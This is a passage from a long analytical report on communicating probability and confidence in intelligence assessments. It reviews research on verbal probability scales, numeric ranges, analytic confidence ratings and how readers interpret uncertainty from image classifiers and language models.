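| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The launcher judgement can easily fall into one of these gaps. If launchers are so rare in the region that a score of 0.90 means only an 8.3% chance of a launcher, the formula gives about a 7% chance of preparations to fire. A British analyst must choose between "remote chance", which stops at about 5%, and "highly unlikely", which starts at about 10%. With a score of 0.77, one analyst might write "likely" and another "highly likely". A reader who looked up either term would find a range that excludes 77%.

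The American ranges share their end points, so 80% belongs to two terms. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, warns that this could make it hard for analysts to choose a term at the edge of a category. Revisions to the scales can also mislead analysts. On the older Defence Intelligence scale, 27.5% was a "realistic possibility", so an analyst comparing an old assessment with a new one might think the threat had fallen when only the wording had changed.

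Replacing scores with words hides the differences between scores in the same range. Calibrated scores of 0.57 and 0.73 are both "likely" in Britain, although the first judgement is wrong 43% of the time and the second 27%. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose moving troops out of missile range does a tenth as much harm as leaving them there during a launch. Moving them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a launch is above 10%. In Britain, "unlikely" means about 25% to 35%, which is entirely above that threshold, so a minister who knows the range can decide from the word alone. If the threshold were 30%, the minister would need a more precise estimate.

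### What analysts and readers mean by the words

Dhami's study closely parallels putting a model's score into words, because the analysts started from a known probability. She invited 60 randomly selected analysts from one British intelligence organisation, and 26 took part. Each saw 11 circles divided into grey and black, with the black share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. For each circle, they described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black.

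The analysts used 145 different phrases between them, not counting close variants. "Likely" covered chances from 60% to 80%, "unlikely" from 10% to 40%, and "possible" from 10% to 60%. The analysts chose their own wording, so these answers show their habits rather than how well they would follow an official list. Dhami also describes a study by Wallsten, Slomi and Ting in which 119 CIA analysts used 170 phrases for a similar task. Each analyst was fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between people. An analyst who always uses "likely" the same way may therefore have little reason to suspect that a colleague uses it differently.

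Ho and colleagues instead asked Canadian and British analysts which number best fitted each phrase. The table shows the average answers.

| Term | US range | Canadian analysts | UK analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 23% | 17% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 31% | 28% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 69% | 74% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 83% | 83% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | 84% | 89% |

Readers understood the middle terms roughly as intended, but not the extreme ones. If a calibrated score of 0.97 becomes "almost certainly", the average reader in these groups would take it to mean 84% or 89%. The Canadians barely distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly". The averages for "remote chance" may exaggerate the problem, since individual answers had a standard deviation of about 31 points and a few very high ones could have raised the average.

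Ho and colleagues then used the Canadian ratings to build a new scale, giving each phrase the range of numbers that it fitted better than any other phrase did. They tested the scale on the British analysts' ratings, which they had not used to build it. On average, 79% of those judgements fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale of the time. But the American scale has narrower ranges at its ends, which a tool that produces many scores near 0 or 1 needs.

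### Printing the range beside the word

Official scales help only the readers who consult them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the American guidelines to 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from published US intelligence reports, two using each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability.

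The first group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the full table, and the third could hover over a word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped the official one by dividing the points the two ranges shared by the distance from the lowest point in either range to the highest. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so a reader's range of 1–15% would share 10 points with it out of the 19 between 1% and 20%, an overlap of 53%.

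| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. In the group with the link, 47% of people opened the table, usually for about two of the eight statements. In the pop-up group, 46% reported using the feature, even though the researchers had added instructions after most people in a pilot missed it. Overlap was 44% among people who used the table and 49% among those who used the pop-up, still well below the overlap with brackets. A definition at the back of an assessment is therefore unlikely to reach many readers.

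The overlap figures understate how well readers' ranges agreed with the official ones. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that the measure penalises anyone whose range is narrower than the official one, even if it lies entirely within the official range. When they reanalysed the data without this penalty, agreement was higher in every group, but the effect of the format did not change. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence.

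"Unlikely", the term for the launcher judgement, had the lowest overlap. Best estimates for the two negative terms also varied more than those for the positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. An analyst could avoid the negative term by saying that the unit is "likely" (72.5%) *not* to be preparing to fire, but this would draw the minister's attention away from the danger.

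### Numbers without the word

Wintle and colleagues did not test numbers alone, so they could not show whether adding a word made a difference. Mandel and Irwin included numbers alone in a study of 1,202 online participants in Canada and the United States. Participants read a scenario about 1,000 displaced civilians, in which an intelligence analyst forecast either that half would survive or that half would die. The forecast gave the chance as a word, a word with its numerical range, or the range alone. The words were "unlikely" (10–40%) and "likely" (60–90%), from NATO's five-term scale. Everyone saw the scale first, though half of those who received only a word saw a version without numbers.

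Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only the word put their best estimate inside the official range. The figure was 69% for those given the range, with or without the word.

In the word-only group, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About 37% of that group answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of people who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Some of these answers may have come from the task itself, because the forecast contained the word "half", which could have suggested 50% to people who saw no other figure. That might also explain why "likely" and "unlikely" fared better in the study by Wintle and colleagues. When Mandel and Irwin excluded the answers near 50%, the numerical format still had an advantage over words, but a much smaller one.

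When a report prints "likely (55–75%)", the range defines the word, but Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may take it for the analyst's margin of uncertainty about the event. This mistake is easier to make with a classifier, because its test results do have margins of uncertainty. If test results give a 68% to 74% chance that the label is correct, a reader who takes 55–75% for that margin will think the evidence is weaker than it is. Mandel and Irwin would print only the analyst's own range, while Ho and colleagues would keep the word and narrow the range beside it when the evidence allows.

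### Whether numbers give false precision

Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence organisations should reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that numerical probabilities are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand the numbers. They think training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the faults of verbal probabilities are inherent. Poor numeracy also seems a weak reason to prefer words, because less numerate people followed the official definitions less well in both online experiments.

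Official bodies have mostly preferred words to numbers. The British guidance leaves out figures to avoid false precision, and American officials have given much the same reason. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, but in 2015 it told analysts that it did not condone using them to express likelihood.

When a tool has been tested, the accuracy figure for its labels rests on data, and a word can misstate that figure. In the image tool's calibration test, 70% of the detections scored near 0.75 were correct, give or take five points. That supports a range of 65% to 75%, which "likely" widens to 55% to 75%. The highest-scoring detections were 80% accurate, which supports a range of about 74% to 86%, from the top of "likely" into "highly likely". Either word would exclude values that the test did not, so the range is more accurate than either.

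The worry about false precision is justified when nobody has tested the tool in the relevant conditions, but replacing the score with words doesn't solve the problem. If detections scored at 0.95 are right only 44% of the time under partial cloud, calling them "almost certain" overstates their reliability just as the score does.

The judgement about firing is harder because the analyst had to estimate a and b. Suppose the analyst would defend any value of a from 20% to 40% and any value of b from 0% to 10%. With s at 0.90, the result could be anywhere from 18% to 37%. Writing "27.5%" would claim too much precision, and so would "unlikely", which covers only about 25% to 35% on the British scale. The false-precision argument is a reason to avoid the decimal point, but not to avoid a range such as "roughly 20% to 40%", which an analyst can widen or narrow as the evidence requires.

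Numbers also keep their precision when passed to another analyst. A second analyst might receive only the British terms, "highly likely" for the label and "unlikely" for preparations if the vehicle is a launcher. With b fixed at 5%, the combined probability could then be anywhere from 21% to 32%, or from 17% to 43% with the nearest American terms. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, observe that experts regularly have to combine estimates given in words, although nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words. In their research, more numerate participants were better at averaging and multiplying numerical probabilities, but numeracy did not help those who received words.

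Probability words can also imply advice. In two experiments, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. A minister told that a missile launch is "unlikely" could conclude that no action is needed, although a 27.5% chance of a launch may be enough to justify moving troops. The experiments give less support to the idea that numbers make forecasters more credible. Numbers raised credibility when a low-probability forecast turned out to be inaccurate, lowered it when the forecast was accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

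From 2004 to 2011, Barnes promoted putting numbers beside the words in his Canadian intelligence unit's reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, he reported that analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but grew used to the practice and paid more attention to their estimates. This account comes from the person who introduced the system, and there was no comparison unit. The analysts' objection would also be stronger where a classifier is involved, because a reader who knows this might assume that software had calculated the chance of firing. The assessment would need to state that the 90% came from testing and that an analyst estimated the 30% and the 5%.

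### How numbers change officials' decisions

Critics also fear that numerical probabilities will make officials too willing to act. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this with 407 national security officials on two US military education programmes. Most were American officers of about lieutenant colonel or colonel rank, and the rest were foreign officers and civilian officials. The researchers ran the same kinds of experiment on 3,017 online participants.

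In the first experiment, people read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. Some saw the probabilities in words and others as percentages. In one version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at a compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive. Participants rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

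| Participants | Proposals | Change in support with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All three | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same officials | This version of the hostage rescue | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 officials, Air University | This version of the hostage rescue | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 online participants | All three | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Expressing the odds as numbers instead of words did not consistently increase support for action in any setting, even when the odds were good. It also did not make people significantly more confident in their decisions. At Air University, support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Participants in the wider experiment were also more willing to gather information when they saw numbers.

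The claim that numbers make officials more cautious has weaker support. Online participants generally became more cautious, but the clear evidence among officials comes from one version of one scenario. The effect is probably real there, because two separate groups reacted in nearly the same way. Across all the proposals, the War College officials showed no significant change.

People who saw the numbers may also have been less keen on the raid because the numbers made it look worse than the words did. Friedman and colleagues converted each word to a figure near the middle of its range on a scale with seven equal parts, but readers may have had better odds in mind. Ho and colleagues found that analysts took "very likely" to mean about 83%, and Wintle and colleagues found that members of the public put "likely" at 75% when it appeared without a context. On those readings, the rescue had a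 62% chance of success as described in words, compared with 52% in the percentages. The risk to civilians was "unlikely" in words and 35% in numbers, but the same members of the public put "unlikely" at 22%.

If so, the experiment still matters to officials because it shows that changing the format can change a decision even when the analysts' view stays the same. It cannot show which decision was better, because a fictional raid has no outcome. The scenarios also stated that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. That reminder, which a score shown alone lacks, may have prevented the false impression of rigour that critics fear.

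### When analysts have to supply the numbers

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 online participants to estimate probabilities for 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. The researchers converted all the answers to comparable values and calculated Brier scores, on which lower is better. Participants who used numbers scored worse than those who used words, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants.

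People who gave numbers chose extreme probabilities more often, and this excess certainty accounted for the difference. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers interpreted the words. The lowest term, "remote", officially covered 0% to 14%, but some people may have used it only for much smaller chances and so appeared less certain than they were. Under two other interpretations of the words, the officials' disadvantage with numbers fell to 6% or 8% but remained statistically significant.

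The problem was concentrated among the weakest estimators. Among people with better-than-average scores, Friedman and colleagues found that numbers and words performed about equally well. They cite research in which an hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence, and a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts that found analysts underconfident overall. Professional analysts may therefore be less prone to overconfidence than these participants were.

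In the launcher case, the analyst can take the 90% from a tested model but still has to supply the 30%. Someone who would have called preparations "unlikely" might write 10% when asked for a figure. The final probability would fall from 27.5% to 9.5%, with no change in the evidence or the classifier's score.

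## How a model's track record enters an analytic confidence rating

The analyst must choose a probability term and also rate the basis for the judgement, which includes the model's test results. But a tested accuracy of 90% is a probability, while "high confidence" describes the grounds for an estimate, whatever the estimate is.

A judgement can be close to certain even when its basis is weak. Suppose a tarpaulin covers the vehicle and the classifier can't label it, but 97% of the vehicles that parked in the same bay last year were launchers. An analyst could reasonably write "almost certain" with no evidence about this particular vehicle. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the similar example of a doctor who runs no tests and tells a patient that they are very unlikely to have a disease because it is rare.

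In 2007, American analysts were virtually certain that a reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar had a military purpose. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling President George W. Bush that it was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But nobody had found the programme's other parts, such as a reprocessing plant, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. Bush decided against a strike. He answered that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and that low confidence made a strike very hard to justify.

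The ODNI research paper, written at the National Intelligence University, calls near-certainty with low confidence nonsensical. Hayden's briefing to Bush suggests that this is too strict. The combination makes sense if general knowledge supports the near-certainty but evidence about the particular case is missing. Bush also seems to have learned something he needed to know from hearing both, though the account comes from Hayden's own memoir.

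### Three meanings of analytic confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that a single confidence level obscures three different aspects of second-order uncertainty, their term for how much credibility an analyst gives to each possible value of a probability.

- Reliability of available evidence: how far the estimate rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to what the analyst believed beforehand.
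- Range of reasonable opinion: how widely the estimates that the analyst considers plausible differ. A narrower range means more confidence.
- Responsiveness to new information: how much the estimate could change with further work, given the time and resources available. Less expected change means more confidence.

A model's test record can show how each of these works. Suppose a developer claims that 90% of its tool's launcher labels are correct, and the analyst gives this claim the same weight as 20 test cases, 18 of them correct. The analyst's unit then runs its own test and finds that 70% of the labels are correct. The combined estimate of the tool's accuracy is the number of correct cases divided by the number of cases:

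after a test of 10 labels: (18 + 7) / (20 + 10) = 83%

after a test of 1,000 labels: (18 + 700) / (20 + 1,000) = 70%

| | 10 labels tested | 1,000 labels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 83% | 70% |
| Estimate without the developer's claim | 67% | 70% |
| 95% range around the combined estimate | 68–94% | 68–73% |
| Combined estimate if 5 of the next 10 labels are correct | 75% | 70% |

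The estimate that leaves out the developer's claim starts from one correct and one incorrect case, a common way to represent having no prior view. After the small test, dropping the claim moves the estimate by about 17 points, so the evidence is not very reliable. The range is also wide, so ten more labels could easily change the answer. After the large test, the estimate is lower but much better supported. On the British scale, a label is "highly likely" to be correct after the small test, but on weak evidence, and "likely" to be correct after the large test, on strong evidence.

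All three measures improve together here because they depend on the number of tests, but they don't always do so. If the satellite fails and no more test images are available, the small-test estimate will stay at 83% and be unresponsive to new information, even though the evidence behind it is as thin as before.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the distinctions can matter to a president. The head of the CIA's team put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60% and told President Obama that the Iraq weapons estimates had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Other estimates were as low as 30% or 40%, and Obama said he found the discussion confusing, according to *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015). Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that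 a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate.

A single estimate would not have told Obama when to act. In autumn 2010 he asked for other ways to collect information about the compound, and by spring 2011 intelligence officials had run out of feasible ones. Waiting longer would have taught them little, and the occupants might have left. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account, this loss of responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that changed over those months, and it determined the timing of the raid. The reactor at al-Kibar was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so Bush could wait and learn more with little risk.

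In standard decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a 70% estimate shouldn't affect a choice that can't wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this, but point out that many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification.

### What the experiments found

An experiment at the US National War College in August 2016 tested whether officials respond to these distinctions, though it did not involve an AI system. The participants were 223 national security professionals. Most were American military officers, 32% came from civilian agencies and 12% were foreign officers.

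Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each proposal included a probability, such as a 60% chance that the hostages were in a compound. This probability was 15 percentage points higher for some participants than for others. Three statements about the analysts' confidence followed in random order, and each had two versions. Analysts had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, disagreed either minimally or significantly, and either did or did not think that further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether decision-makers should approve the proposal, whether they should gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically problematic or hard to defend publicly, with a separate rating for each of these last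 two concerns.

The probability and each of the three statements significantly affected at least two of the four ratings. Support for action depended significantly on the probability and on the statements about disagreement and the prospect of change, but the effect of the statement about reliable evidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The prospect of change affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other rating, which suggests that participants understood what the statement was about and did not merely count good and bad signs.

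Disagreement was less predictable. Friedman and Zeckhauser had expected it to matter most for the political and ethical ratings, but it mattered most for willingness to wait, and only when the estimate was unlikely to change:

| Average support for waiting (out of 7) | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

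They suggest that officials first asked whether waiting would produce useful information, and hesitated over the analysts' disagreement only if it would not. They consider this sensible, but that is debatable, because waiting is unlikely to settle the disagreement if further investigation won't change the analysts' views. The officials may just have been uncomfortable acting while experts disagreed.

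These officials also had an advantage over most readers of intelligence, because each aspect of confidence came in its own plain sentence. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell whether the evidence is thin, the analysts disagree or the answer may soon change. The experiment therefore supports explaining a rating more than giving the rating alone.

The other experiment tested whether people could make the same distinctions about their own estimates. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,000 nonexperts each answered ten of 20 forecasting questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election. For each question, they gave a probability, then rated on five-point scales whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether their own answer could change with further study.

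Participants gave the same level of confidence on all three scales only 17% of the time. On 25% of the forecasts, their highest and lowest levels were at least three points apart. Careless answers could have produced such differences, so Friedman and Zeckhauser checked whether the differences followed a pattern from question to question. After accounting for how certain the forecast was and for the other two confidence ratings, 65% of the differences between questions were significant at the 5% level, far more than chance would produce. For the Clinton question, participants reported unusually good evidence and an unusually low chance that their answers would change, but they also thought reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

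Untrained people can apparently distinguish the three ideas. The analysis did not test whether forecasts with higher confidence ratings were more accurate, which an official would want to know before relying on the ratings.

### Different criteria in different American agencies

American agencies have not agreed on what confidence levels mean. After Directive 203 required them in 2007, most organisations adopted high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria, according to the research paper released by ODNI. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and nature of the analysts' assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. If a well-tested classifier were the main source on a unit known to use decoys, an agency that considered deception could reasonably report moderate confidence while another reported high.

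The meaning of "confidence" has also changed. In the 1950s, it usually referred to the margin of error around an estimated number, such as a Soviet production figure. In 1984 an intelligence committee issued a "Confidence Level Table" that was really a scale of probability terms. Complaints from senior readers led to guidance in 2013 that separated confidence from probability in the President's daily briefing, but agencies were still revising their own rules in December 2018. One analyst wrote that they were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales."

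The paper sets out four options and asks readers which they prefer: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. It mentions AI mainly as a reason to revisit the problem. Its information ends in April 2019, so practice may have changed since.

### The Turing report's single rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a way for British analysts to use a model's test results in a written assessment. The analyst starts with technical measures such as error rates, precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real launchers that the tool detects). The analyst also considers sourcing information, such as where the training data came from and who supplied the model. The analyst simplifies all this into two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and uses them to produce one "statistical confidence" rating. The analyst then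 takes that rating into account when choosing a Probability Yardstick term and writing the statement that accompanies the Analytical Confidence Rating.

The aim is to spare officials technical detail they may not be able to interpret, while leaving the analyst responsible for evaluating it. This is reasonable, but each simplification removes something an analyst may need. If a tool has high precision and low recall, its detections are good evidence that launchers are present, but an empty result is poor evidence that they are absent. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. The origin of the training data has no obvious place in either dimension, since a model trained on images an opponent had tampered with might still be accurate and consistent in every test.

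The last step, reducing two dimensions to one, causes the most trouble. The report's text contains no rule for combining accuracy and consistency, so suppose an analyst weights them equally. Two classifiers have each had eight quarterly tests. One is consistently mediocre, and the other is usually excellent but erratic.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher labels that were correct | 65% in every test | 98% in six tests, 58% in two |
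| Average | 65% | 88% |
| Accuracy | Low | High |
| Consistency | High | Low |
| Statistical confidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Yardstick term for the average | Likely | Highly likely |
| Basis for using the average on a new image | Strong | Weak |

Both models are rated "moderate", but an analyst should treat them differently. With the steady model, the analyst can write that the vehicle is "likely" to be a launcher and be fairly sure that 65% is the right figure. More tests of the model would add little, so the analyst needs another source, such as an intercepted message.

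With the erratic model, it is most useful to find out what went wrong in the two bad tests. If cloud was the cause and today's image is clear, the probability rises from 88% to 98%, or "almost certain". If today's image is cloudy, it falls to 58%. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the erratic model's estimate is much more responsive to new information than the steady model's, but an analyst who receives only the word "moderate" can't tell which model produced the estimate.

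### Counting the same weakness twice

The single rating also makes it easy to penalise a model twice for the same fault. The erratic model's average already includes its bad tests:

(6/8 × 98%) + (2/8 × 58%) = 88%

Those tests have lowered the probability from 98% to 88%. If the analyst then changes "highly likely" to "likely" because the model's statistical confidence is only moderate, they lower it again. The official who reads "likely" with "moderate confidence" may mentally lower it a third time, by a few more points.

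Analysts can still cite the bad tests in the confidence statement without counting them twice. The average accuracy of 88% should inform the probability term, and the spread, from 58% to 98%, should inform the confidence rating. Analysts should explain the spread in the statement because the average does not show it. Combining the two into one number would hide how much of the weakness came from low accuracy and how much from inconsistency.

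Britain's PHIA standards already require analysts to use the same facts twice. Analysts must consider the reliability of their information and possible deception in their analysis, then describe the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence base, where appropriate, in a confidence statement or similar. This works if the statement explains the estimate, but readers who discount the estimate further because of the statement count the same weaknesses twice.

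The Turing scheme would probably work better if it had only two dimensions. The analyst would use the model's accuracy in similar conditions to estimate the probability that the label is correct, and would use consistency, the number of tests and the origin of the data in the confidence statement. The analyst would also have to keep the model's rating separate from the rating of the whole judgement, which covers the crew's intentions as well as the label.

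Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, proposes different definitions of certainty and confidence. Analysts' certainty about a judgement would depend on the strength of the evidence, the assumptions and the chance of deception. Confidence would describe only how thoroughly they had worked, scored from 0 to 4 on each of six criteria, such as the time available, the range of people involved and whether they had examined alternatives. A model's accuracy would then affect certainty, and the care taken in evaluating the model would affect confidence.

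This would remove much of the double counting, although one of Levin's criteria still gives a lower score when information comes from very few sources. A serious drawback is that a careful team with almost no evidence could report fairly high confidence, and an official in Bush's position might miss the warning that mattered at al-Kibar. Some evidence suggests that thoroughness is worth reporting. In the same journal issue, Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, examined assessments that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote to qualify. More rigorous assessments tended to make more successful predictions, but rigour was less strongly linked than expected to the precision of the probabilities.

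Levin calls his criteria hypothetical, and Hughes and colleagues say their concept emerged from their research but do not report a trial of it. In a fairly simple trial, researchers could give analysts the record of either the steady or the erratic model, show some of them both dimensions and others only the combined rating, and compare the probability terms and confidence ratings they chose.

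## How readers take the uncertainty that language models express

Suppose the analyst working on the launcher image also has an intercepted message, which a language model has translated and summarised as "The unit will probably move on Tuesday." The word "probably" may come from the sender, or the model may have added it because the recording was poor. The model may also use such words regardless of how reliable the summary is. An image classifier attaches a score to every label, but a language model normally returns only text. Developers who want a number can take it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, from how often repeated answers agree, or from the model's statement of its confidence.

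### Token probabilities

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, combine the probabilities of an answer's n tokens into one score:

confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

A score based on token probabilities measures how predictable the wording was. Suppose a summary has 20 tokens, and the model gave 19 of them a probability of 0.99 but gave "Tuesday", the only word that matters, 0.50. The score is still 0.96. The score can also be too low. If the model splits a probability of 0.80 evenly between two phrases that mean the same day, each phrase gets only 0.40.

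Testers can avoid some of this by reading the probability of a single token. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the letter of the answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) describes a method for open questions. After the model answers "897" to "What is 952 − 55?", the tester adds a true-or-false prompt and reads the probability of the token "True". Both methods require access to token probabilities, which an agency using a commercial model may not have.

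### Agreement across repeated answers

Developers can also put the same question to the model several times and measure how much the answers differ. In the version called semantic entropy, they first group answers that have the same meaning, so that different wordings do not count as disagreement. They then calculate:

entropy = −(sum over groups of share × ln share)

If six of ten summaries give Tuesday as the day the unit moves and four give Thursday, the entropy is 0.67, and if all ten agree, it is zero. It would also be zero if the model misread a code word the same way every time, so agreement is weak evidence against a consistent error.

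Tao and colleagues left these methods out of their main comparison because they take a lot of computation and measure uncertainty about the question, not about a particular answer. For example, an analyst given the "Thursday" summary would see the same 0.67 as one given the "Tuesday" summary.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to gauge a language model's uncertainty is to ask it for a number or to read the hedging words in its answer, such as "might" or "probably". The numbers are often too high. Tanneru and colleagues found that almost all of them were near the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that stated confidence is worse calibrated in languages with little training data, such as Hindi and Amharic. This is a serious weakness in a tool that translates intercepted messages.

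Hedging phrases have to be converted to numbers before anyone can compare them. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), developers can assign each phrase a value from human ratings, learn the values from test data, or have a second model interpret the phrase in context. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3.

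Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities, stated numbers and hedging words in 80 models, using a hard set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured expected calibration error and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Hedging words did best on both measures, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on average.

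This surprising result depends on a second language model that scored the hedges, and the researchers checked its scoring only in a small experiment. Small models often ignored the instructions. The scoring model treated those answers as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so some of the success with small models did not come from hedging.

Other studies disagree about whether stated confidence works better than token probabilities, and the 2024 survey cites evidence on both sides. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define the token-probability measure. Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, while many other researchers use only the probability of the token that gives the answer.

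The evidence on training also conflicts. Tao and colleagues found that training after the initial stage and reasoning before answering both improved calibration in Qwen3 models, contrary to the evidence that Mattei and Loureiro cite. The studies may have measured different kinds of confidence. Developers have also replaced most of the models that Tao and colleagues tested, so these results may not hold for current ones.

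Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model with reliable uncertainty estimates. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models in the comparison but was poorly calibrated, while a Qwen3 model about 15 points less accurate was among the best at estimating uncertainty. AUROC, which here measures how well uncertainty estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, was on average over 10% better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, the subjects closer to most intelligence questions.

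Even good confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that AUROC, a measure of this separation, usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model is wrong 25% of the time, and its developers want to cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they would have to withhold more than half of the 750 right ones, so users would receive fewer than 375 right answers and up to 20 wrong ones.

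### What readers infer from a fluent answer

Most users never see these scores. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer's reliability from the text alone. They recruited 301 Americans online without selecting for expertise. In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its normal explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities.

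| Model and question type | AUROC of the model's own scores | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' scores therefore contained information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident, giving high probabilities to many wrong answers.

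The selection of questions may exaggerate this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across the models' confidence levels, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected higher accuracy, but that wouldn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the expressed confidence and length of the explanations. Each explanation began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and the short ones had a median of 34. A third, shortest version had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and the confidence phrase.

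Readers adjusted their estimates to the hedge, as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be chance. All the explanations were fluent, so the experiment cannot show how much fluency itself increases trust. A full paragraph on why the unit is moving on Tuesday deserves no more belief than a single sentence saying that it is, unless the paragraph includes something the analyst can check.

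Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose hedging matches its confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low confidence score. With these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the normal explanations.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people who learned that an answer was doubtful had no better answer to replace it with. An analyst who can check the original recording, or ask a colleague who speaks the language, might find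 one.

### Whether first-person hedges reduce overreliance

In a preregistered experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues studied 404 people answering medical questions. When a model's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because participants overrelied less on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained.

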